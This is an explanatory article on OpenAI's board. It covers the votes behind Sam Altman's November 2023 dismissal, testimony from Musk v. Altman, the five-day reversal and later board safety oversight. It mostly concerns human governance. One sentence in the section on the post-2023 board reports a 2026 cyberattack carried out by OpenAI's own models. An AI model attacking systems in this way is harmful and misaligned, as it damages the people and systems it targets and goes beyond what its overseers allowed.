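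Executives did disclose some conflicts of interest to the directors. When OpenAI considered a large energy agreement with Helion, a nuclear fusion company, Altman and Brockman disclosed their financial interest in Helion and did not vote. Zilis was still uneasy, because Helion had not shown that it could produce energy at scale and the deal was unlike any other the board had considered. Disclosure and abstention worked as a safeguard against the conflict of interest, but the remaining directors still had to judge a speculative technology.

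### From nine directors to six

Only the directors could elect or remove directors, but Altman had considerable influence over who served. He invited Zilis to join. In 2022, after she disclosed that Musk had fathered her children, the board considered whether she should stay. Altman testified that keeping her was "a close call", and that he did so partly to stay on friendly terms with Musk.

Reid Hoffman's departure in early 2023 is another example. Hoffman said publicly that he was leaving to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded Inflection AI, a competitor. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* cited anonymous people familiar with the situation, who said that Altman had insisted he go. The two accounts are compatible, because Altman could have pressed Hoffman to leave over a real conflict.

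Zilis also left because of a competitor, Musk's company xAI. Wang reports that Zilis stepped down after Musk launched it, but Altman testified that Musk announced it shortly after she resigned. Both could be true if Musk formed the company before announcing it. Will Hurd left that summer while running for the Republican presidential nomination. None of the three is known to have resigned over AI safety.

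The remaining six directors could not agree on who should fill the vacancies. The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) reported that they had argued about it for months. It is less clear who supported which candidates. Three of the six were employees (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three were outsiders (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). Any new director could have tipped the balance in later votes, so each side had a strong reason to block the other's candidates. This plausibly explains the deadlock, though no director has confirmed it.

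### How many votes Toner and McCauley needed

Each director had one vote, and a decision at a meeting needed a majority of those present. At least half the board plus one had to attend, which meant four of the six directors. The table applies the 2016 bylaws to the 2023 board and, for comparison, to a full board of nine.

| Vote | Votes needed | Votes needed besides Toner's and McCauley's |
|---|---|---|
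| Nine directors, all present | 5 | 3 |
| Six directors, all present | 4 | 2 |
| Six directors, four or five present | 3 | 1 |
| Electing or removing a director in writing, without a meeting | 4 of 6 | 2 |

The third row describes a more limited power than it seems to. Toner, McCauley and one ally could have dismissed Altman against the wishes of the other three directors only if just one or two of those three came to the meeting. If all three came, the vote would be tied and the proposal would fail. If none came, too few directors would be present to hold a vote.

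The rule about financial stakes could also have lowered the number of votes needed. Altman's testimony implies that Brockman and Sutskever both held equity, so neither could have voted on matters such as payouts to investors. With only four directors voting, Toner and McCauley would have needed one more vote. But it is not clear that the rule covered dismissing a chief executive.

Semafor suggested that the smaller board put Altman at a disadvantage and that Hoffman might have had the stature to save him. On a board of nine, the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman would have been one vote short. They would have needed Hoffman, Hurd or Zilis, and Zilis later testified that several incidents had made her doubt Altman's candour. The departures also helped Altman, because the six outsiders on the nine-member board could have dismissed him without any employee's support, while the three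 who remained by November 2023 needed an employee to join them.

Two directors could call a special meeting with 48 hours' notice, but they could not pass a proposal or block one that the other four supported. Under the 2016 bylaws, four directors could remove the other two by signing a written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. The four would then be the entire board and could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written agreement.

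## Why did OpenAI's board dismiss Sam Altman, and did effective altruism play a part?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI announced that its board had dismissed Altman. The four directors behind the decision, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, said they could no longer rely on what he told them. Because McCauley and Toner had ties to effective altruism, some people blamed the movement's beliefs instead. Later sworn testimony from OpenAI's former leaders supports the directors' explanation much better. But concern about dangerous AI may have led the directors to judge Altman's alleged dishonesty more severely than others would have.

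### From private complaints to the vote

The complaints came from two of Altman's senior colleagues. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote a document in 2022 about his management style, his lack of transparency and the chaotic way he set priorities, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

Sutskever, the chief scientist, testified in a sworn pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces parts of his testimony. He had made no plans because removing Altman had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession.

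In autumn 2023, Sutskever told Toner about problems with Altman's management and discussed them with all three outside directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

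Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in an email designed to disappear, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to shut the discussions down. When a lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman.

The examples that came up in the deposition were mostly about how Altman treated his executives. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also alleged subtle retaliation against Murati after she gave Altman feedback, and criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's earlier demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

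The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement contained no examples, and no complaint about the speed of OpenAI's work or the safety of its products. Brockman lost his position as chairman. Murati, who already led OpenAI's research and product work, became interim chief executive, which is mild evidence against a plan to slow the company down. Field dates the vote to 16 November, the day before the announcement.

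### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023, a few weeks before the vote, Toner published a paper she had co-written, comparing the signals AI companies give about their commitment to safety. In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer described it as criticising OpenAI. Sutskever could not recall the criticism but remembered that the paper praised Anthropic. He found publishing it a "strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether to ask Toner to leave the board, and supported the idea at least at one point.

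The paper could be taken as a sign that Toner wanted OpenAI to behave more like Anthropic. That suspicion grew when it emerged that the board had briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic on a call after the vote, although Toner denies arranging the call, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

The quarrel also suggests a motive unrelated to effective altruism. If Toner knew that Altman was discussing her removal, she had a personal reason to act against him. The other outside directors would have had a reason too, because removing her from the six-member board would have given the three employees, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, a majority over the two remaining outsiders. But to remove her at a full meeting, the three would have needed a fourth vote, from D'Angelo or McCauley.

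Neither motive explains what Sutskever did. He had considered removing Altman long before the paper came out, and he voted with Toner soon after supporting her removal. The quarrel may still have made the outside directors more willing to listen to him.

### The two explanations

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument that effective altruism led to Altman's dismissal. He wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have delayed the benefits of AI. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, read this as a reference to Toner's ties to the movement, and described the movement as tending to favor caution about building AGI. On this explanation, the directors removed Altman because they wanted OpenAI to develop AI more slowly or more cautiously than he did.

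Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the decision was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. She said the board had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. On X, she wrote that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

Neither Khosla nor Toner was speaking under oath, and both had something at stake. Khosla had money in OpenAI, and Toner was defending an unpopular decision over which she had lost her board seat when Altman returned. She also declined to discuss the specific events behind the dismissal, which made her explanation hard to check.

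The two explanations imply different evidence. If effective altruist beliefs led to the decision, Toner or McCauley would probably have started the process, and the case against Altman would have mostly concerned risky products or the pace of development. If the board dismissed him over his honesty, the complaints should have come from people who worked with him, and colleagues without ties to the movement should describe the same behaviour. Some evidence could fit both explanations, because a chief executive can mislead a board about safety.

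### What the witnesses said under oath

Most of the sworn evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The suit was not about the dismissal, but Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

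The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle why the board dismissed Altman. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that jurors did not decide whether Microsoft had helped in any wrongdoing. OpenAI's victory therefore does not show that Altman was honest with the board or that the directors were right to remove him.

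The testimony is still more useful than the public statements of 2023, because the witnesses were under oath and lawyers could press them for details. The table lists the five main witnesses to the dismissal.

| Witness | Position before the dismissal | Sworn testimony | Interests that could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Director and chief scientist | Deposition in October 2025; in court on 11 May 2026 | Owned a stake in OpenAI; had founded another AI company; wrote the memo |
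| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Recorded deposition, shown on 6 May 2026 | Had co-founded another AI company; supplied much of the memo's evidence |
| Helen Toner | Director | Video deposition, shown in May 2026 | Voted for the dismissal and lost her seat |
| Tasha McCauley | Director | Video deposition, shown on 7 May 2026 | Voted for the dismissal and lost her seat |
| Sam Altman | Director and chief executive | In court on 12 May 2026 | Defendant; Musk wanted the court to remove him |

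Sutskever's financial interest in OpenAI makes his criticism of Altman more credible. He valued his stake at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he stood to lose a great deal if his testimony damaged the company. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He still stood by the memo's accusations. He had changed sides during the crisis and supported Altman's return, but he testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

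Toner's testimony matched what she had said in 2023. She said the starting point was Sutskever's decision to share his concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". The board's ignorance of ChatGPT's release was part of the pattern. It convinced her that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

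McCauley described "buckets of concerns": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and the worries senior executives had expressed. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said his behaviour had caused repeated crises and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The board was also hearing that others at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty.

Murati had no vote and no known tie to effective altruism. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", and that he was sometimes deceptive with her. She also said he had undermined her as technology chief and pitted executives against each other. But Khaleej Times reported that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Field, however, describes evidence that she privately supported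 the board's initial decision while also communicating with Altman about his possible return.

Altman disagreed with all four. He said that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. When Musk's lawyer told him that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that", as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and insisted that it was all miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He therefore agreed with the directors that trust had broken down, but not that he had deceived anyone. His explanation does not support Khosla's theory.

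### How good was the evidence against Altman?

Murati's testimony about a safety review is the clearest first-hand example of the alleged dishonesty. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed models before release. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, Altman told her the legal department had said a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, did not need this review. A lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the department, and his account did not match Altman's, which she described as a "misalignment" between the two men.

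Sutskever relied on Murati's account when he included the incident in his memo. In his deposition, he admitted he had never asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed one. He also had not checked the memo's claim about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. Sutskever had heard that claim from Murati, who had heard it from another OpenAI executive.

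OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo. Sutskever said it had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. His memo suggested that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he did not know whether they had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but had not learned any facts that changed his view.

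The witnesses' similar complaints are weaker evidence than they seem because the four people making them are not four independent sources. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and the outside directors relied on both of them. The directors also had some direct experience, such as ChatGPT's unannounced release and the missing GPT-4 safety approvals that Toner reportedly discovered.

This weakness matters more for judging Altman than for judging the directors' motives. A director who believed a false accusation would still have acted out of concern about honesty. To show that effective altruism was the real reason, critics would need evidence that Toner and McCauley did not believe the complaints or would have removed Altman without them. The published testimony contains no evidence of either.

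Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The haste could also mean that the directors had already made up their minds. Another plausible reason is that they feared Altman's reaction. Sutskever had expected Altman to stop the discussions if he heard about them, and a longer inquiry would have involved more people and been harder to keep secret. The secrecy also left Altman no chance to correct mistakes in the memo.

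### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI released a summary of the findings in March 2024 but did not publish a full report.

WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman. According to the summary of its review, the directors did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of AI development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The finding about pace contradicts the claim that the directors acted to slow OpenAI down.

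WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November accurately described the board's decision and its reasons. This confirmed that the directors believed Altman had not been candid with them, but the summary does not settle whether they were right.

WilmerHale was more critical of how the board had acted. It found that the directors had moved quickly, without giving key stakeholders advance notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. This is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the announcement. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

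An obvious limitation of the review is that it began after OpenAI had rehired Altman, a decision the committee went on to endorse. A finding that the crisis had nothing to do with safety was convenient for a company that needed its customers' confidence. Zilis, who worked for Musk, testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened, which concerned her "more than anything else". When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about new directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, he said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but he felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

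The review also reached a conclusion less convenient for the new leadership. Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters it had found that the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). If WilmerHale had found that two directors were secretly pursuing the aims of an outside movement, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to publish it. The review was not independent enough to settle the question by itself, but its account of the directors' motives agrees with the later sworn testimony.

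WilmerHale's finding appears to conflict with the memo on one point: it ruled out product safety as a cause, yet the memo included the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review. The directors probably cared about being misled, which damages trust even when a product turns out to be safe, and did not claim that the model was dangerous.

### Did concern about AI make the lapses seem more serious?

Sutskever's and D'Angelo's votes are strong evidence against the effective altruism explanation. Neither had ties to the movement like Toner's or McCauley's, and with all six directors present, the dismissal needed both their votes. Sutskever had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 and had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy. He did not favour Anthropic's founders in his memo either. He thought Dario Amodei's earlier demands were unfair and that Altman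 should have rejected them outright.

Toner's and McCauley's votes were just as necessary, however, and different directors in their seats might have voted to keep Altman. Sutskever had been waiting for a board on which most members were not obviously Altman's friends, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo all fit that description. Their independence from Altman may have mattered more than any shared belief.

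The votes also cannot be used to separate the influence of effective altruism from that of concern about AI, because Sutskever shared that concern. According to Fortune (2024), The New York Times reported that he had raised alarms about Altman paying too little attention to AI's risks. At trial he said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AGI. He saw honesty and safety as connected, because he doubted that an organisation with such a leader could build AGI safely.

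A person can reach a similar conclusion without any special concern about AI. Schizer, Musk's expert witness on nonprofit governance, considered the allegation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was needed. He testified that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. He assumed the allegation was true, which the trial never established. But his reasoning shows that the charity's legal purpose gave every director a reason to treat dishonesty about safety as serious.

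Murati's position suggests that the main disagreement was over how to respond to Altman's conduct. She knew many of the complaints first-hand and testified that Altman had been deceptive, yet she wanted him to stay. After the dismissal she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she said the board had not followed a process that people could trust. An executive responsible for keeping the company running could easily put more weight on its survival than an outside director whose job was to supervise it.

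Views about AI probably affected that choice too. McCauley testified that the board increasingly doubted whether it was exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". If she expected OpenAI's next systems to be much more dangerous, waiting to see whether Altman became more candid would have seemed riskier to her than to someone who expected ordinary software. Toner said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there was no clear-cut way to test whether they were safe. A director who believed that had to rely heavily on what executives told the board, so a dishonest chief executive would worry her more. This connection is an inference, because Toner did not draw it in the published accounts of her testimony.

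These views are common among effective altruists who work on AI, and Toner and McCauley may have developed them partly through the movement. But Sutskever was also worried about AI's risks, and OpenAI had publicly warned about them. So the movement probably influenced the decision only indirectly, if at all. It could have helped shape how the two directors assessed the danger of keeping Altman, without giving them a separate agenda.

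Toner's remark after the vote is the best evidence that effective altruism had a larger influence. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Robison reported that she defended the idea again in December 2023. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but at that moment his answer was "definitely 'No'".

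Toner was evidently willing to put the mission far above the company's survival, and another director who shared her view of Altman was not prepared to go as far. Toner's remark is weaker evidence of why she voted to dismiss him, because she made it afterwards, in an argument about whether to reverse the decision. It was also close to OpenAI's stated policy. The company had told investors since 2019 that its mission came before their returns, and a director with no connection to effective altruism could have taken that promise just as literally.

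## Why was the dismissal reversed within five days?

OpenAI's directors reversed the decision themselves, since no investor or employee had the power to overrule them. But within three days of Altman's dismissal, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered to hire them. If the directors had held out, they would probably have kept legal control of the company but lost almost all of its staff.

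### From Friday to Wednesday

The board told Murati on Thursday night, 16 November, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents from Musk's lawsuit, reports that she phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was dismissed. They told him at noon on Friday, Pacific time, and announced it immediately. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

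By Saturday morning Altman was on a call with the board. That evening Nadella forwarded him a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Within hours, Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

The directors briefly considered merging with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever testified that the proposal was for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He said he was "very unhappy about it", while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

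On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch. Shortly after midnight Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft.

The staff's letter became public before 7 a.m. on Monday, according to time-stamped headlines in The Information (2023). More than 500 people had signed when InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* appeared. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft unless the three directors holding out reinstated Altman and resigned.

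Murati and Sutskever both signed the staff letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board quit. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," Sutskever wrote on X, quoted in South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. At trial he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt to save OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

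Even after Sutskever sided with Altman, the other three directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, could still outvote Sutskever. On Tuesday Shear talked to the directors while Altman discussed possible new directors with Microsoft by text message. OpenAI announced late that night that Altman would return, and the crisis was over by Wednesday, 22 November.

### The staff's shares

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was in its final stages and could have closed the following month. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that a group led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of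 stock, and possibly more. Divided equally among 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each. The average employee would have received less, because former employees and some investors could sell too.

By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell shares no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price, according to a report from The Information republished by The Loadstar. Plans for the sale resumed as soon as Altman returned, but it was delayed until 2024.

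The staff therefore had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. Employees who quit would normally lose their unvested equity, the shares they could keep only by staying longer, but Microsoft was prepared to cover that loss. It estimated that taking on OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost roughly $25 billion, as Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. It is unclear how much of this the staff knew when they signed. Salesforce, another software company, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

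Some people signed for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she wanted Altman back because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her testimony suggests that not all 747 signatures were votes of confidence in Altman or evidence of greed.

### Microsoft's influence

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, built supercomputers for it, and obtained an exclusive licence to sell its technology, although OpenAI could sell it too. Because of the licence, staff who left OpenAI could probably have continued much of their work at Microsoft.

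Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" for the directors as they considered how best to serve the charity's mission. The offer made the staff's threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more power to demand his job back, as Luciano-Adams reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026). Her explanation fits the order of events, since the staff published their letter a few hours after Nadella's announcement.

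The evidence that Microsoft used its computing power as a threat is weaker. Robison wrote that Microsoft was working quickly to use it as a bargaining chip, but GeekWire's account of the court documents describes no threat to withdraw it. Microsoft may not have needed to make that threat, because the directors knew how heavily OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers.

Microsoft's contractual rights were also of limited use. Under the 2019 investment agreement, it could effectively veto "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure. If that right still applied in 2023, Microsoft could have blocked a merger with Anthropic. But the decisions GeekWire lists do not include choosing a chief executive, so the veto would not have protected Altman.

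Nadella said that hiring OpenAI's staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse. He was also worried that Microsoft's customers would lose confidence, and Courthouse News reports that he tried to reassure them that their services would continue. This doesn't show how many would have left. Venture capital investors also pressed for Altman's return, although they had no vote.

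### The missing explanation

The directors never gave the staff or Microsoft a detailed explanation. Nadella testified that he could not get a specific reason from them beyond the public statement that Altman had not been consistently candid. He suspected jealousy or poor communication, and called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Fortune (2023) reported that on the Monday of the crisis he told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft wanted more influence over OpenAI's governance. Nadella may have been hard to persuade because he had a large investment to protect, but Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, also pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

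The directors may have stayed silent partly because publishing the evidence would have exposed Murati just after they had put her in charge of the company. They may also have seen little need to prepare a public case. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

Toner said that one of OpenAI's lawyers also pressured her, telling her that the dismissal might bring down the company and that she would breach her fiduciary duties (her legal duties as a director) if she did not resign immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic. The lawyer's argument was open to challenge, because the directors owed their duty to the charity's mission. But Toner probably made it harder to reassure the staff by telling executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with that mission.

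### The settlement

| Person | Before the dismissal | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | Chief executive, no board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman of the board | President, no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | Left the board; remained at OpenAI until May 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Director |
| Tasha McCauley | Director | Left the board |
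| Helen Toner | Director | Left the board |
| Bret Taylor | No role | Chairman of the board |
| Larry Summers | No role | Director |

Altman's two main concessions were giving up his board seat and accepting an internal investigation into his conduct. On Tuesday morning he still hoped for a board of five. Nadella asked him whether the plan was for Summers, another person and "you three", which suggests that Altman expected to be a director. Later that day Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor responsible for the investigation. He told Microsoft's executives, "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

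Toner and McCauley obtained a review of the evidence by people other than Altman, and D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, stayed on the board. Neither Altman nor Brockman could vote on the new board's decisions. The directors could bargain for these substantial terms, even though almost the entire staff wanted them to resign, because Altman needed their agreement. Taylor later testified that the outgoing board had, technically, appointed the new one. But Altman was off the board for less than four months and rejoined in March 2024.

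Microsoft also influenced who might replace them. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes text messages in which Microsoft executives discussed more than a dozen candidates with Altman. Nadella acknowledged that he had opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

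Nadella said that Altman had started these discussions and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions. Summers joined the board even though Smith, at Microsoft, considered him "so mercurial" that appointing him was too risky. The messages show that Altman wanted Microsoft's approval for the new board, but not that the outgoing directors let Microsoft choose it.

### Could the directors have made the decision hold?

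Critics can point to several avoidable mistakes. The directors gave Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, a few minutes' notice, withheld their reasons from the staff, and appointed an interim chief executive who soon tried to reverse their decision. If the staff and Microsoft mainly wanted stability, they might have accepted a respected successor and a convincing explanation.

A more pessimistic view is that no explanation could have overcome the financial interests opposed to the dismissal. Time described a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity, and quoted The New York Times' conclusion that "AI belongs to the capitalists now". The share sale gave employees a reason to oppose the dismissal from the first day, and Microsoft's offer then greatly reduced what they would lose by leaving.

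Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. This is the best evidence that a fuller explanation would probably not have been enough to sustain the dismissal once the company seemed close to collapse. But both signed after the revolt had begun, so their signatures do not show how the staff would have reacted to a detailed explanation on Friday.

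Researchers also started resigning before Microsoft made its offer, so the offer cannot have started the revolt, although it made the threat of a mass exit believable. The directors probably had their best chance to win people over between Friday afternoon and Sunday night, but they had not made a public case for the dismissal and had no chief executive who supported it. Better preparation might have worked, but after Microsoft's announcement they had little chance of keeping the staff without reversing the dismissal.

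Sutskever has criticized himself more openly than the other three directors have. He called the process rushed and testified that second-hand information should be "an invitation for further investigation". These remarks are closer to regret about how the directors prepared the dismissal than to a claim that Altman should have stayed.

Toner and McCauley expressed no similar regret in the published accounts of their testimony. In a 2024 article for The Economist, quoted by Time, they argued that self-regulation by AI companies would be unenforceable without external oversight, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". They wrote that governments had to play an active role, and did not propose a stronger company board as the answer.

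## Who has overseen safety on OpenAI's board since 2023?

After Altman's return, OpenAI rebuilt its board mostly with people from business, law, finance and national security. Since September 2024, a small committee of directors has overseen safety, with the power to block a model's release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. He was the board's only AI safety researcher until Paul Christiano joined in September 2026.

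### From three directors to eleven

The interim board of November 2023 consisted of Adam D'Angelo, the economist Larry Summers, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. None of them specialised in AI safety. Earlier that year, Summers had said he had "no doubt" AI would eventually bring very large benefits, according to Fortune (2023), though that view doesn't rule out concern about the risks.

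In March 2024 the board readmitted Altman and added three executives: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had led the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined in June. OpenAI said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. When OpenAI appointed Kolter in August, it noted that his research includes automated ways to test how robust AI models are.

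The later additions came from finance. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, was on the board by October 2025, and two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their arrival with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Vince was to chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*.

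Summers and Simo had left by September 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) listed ten directors shortly before Christiano joined, and the table adds him to that list.

| Director of the OpenAI Foundation | Field | Joined | Also a director of OpenAI Group PBC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Technology business | Before November 2023 | Yes |
| Bret Taylor (chairman) | Software business | November 2023 | Yes |
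| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Rejoined March 2024 | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Medicine and philanthropy | March 2024 | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Corporate law | March 2024 | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | National security | June 2024 | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning and AI safety | August 2024 | No |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investment | By October 2025 | Yes |
| David Vélez | Banking | July 2026 | Yes |
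| Robin Vince | Banking | July 2026 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment | September 2026 | No, non-voting observer |

For almost nine months after Toner and McCauley left, the board had no specialist in AI safety. The new directors' experience still had some relevance to safety. Nakasone had spent years on computer security, and the most serious known incident at OpenAI in 2026 was a cyberattack by its own models. A company preparing to go public also needs directors who understand audits. But the board did not directly replace Toner's expertise as a researcher of AI policy and accidents.

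### The Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, it was much weaker than it later became and could only make recommendations to the full board. The first directors on it were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. Staff also sat on it, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and head of security Matt Knight. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safety practices over 90 days, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* reported. Altman and his staff were therefore helping to judge safety practices they were responsible for.

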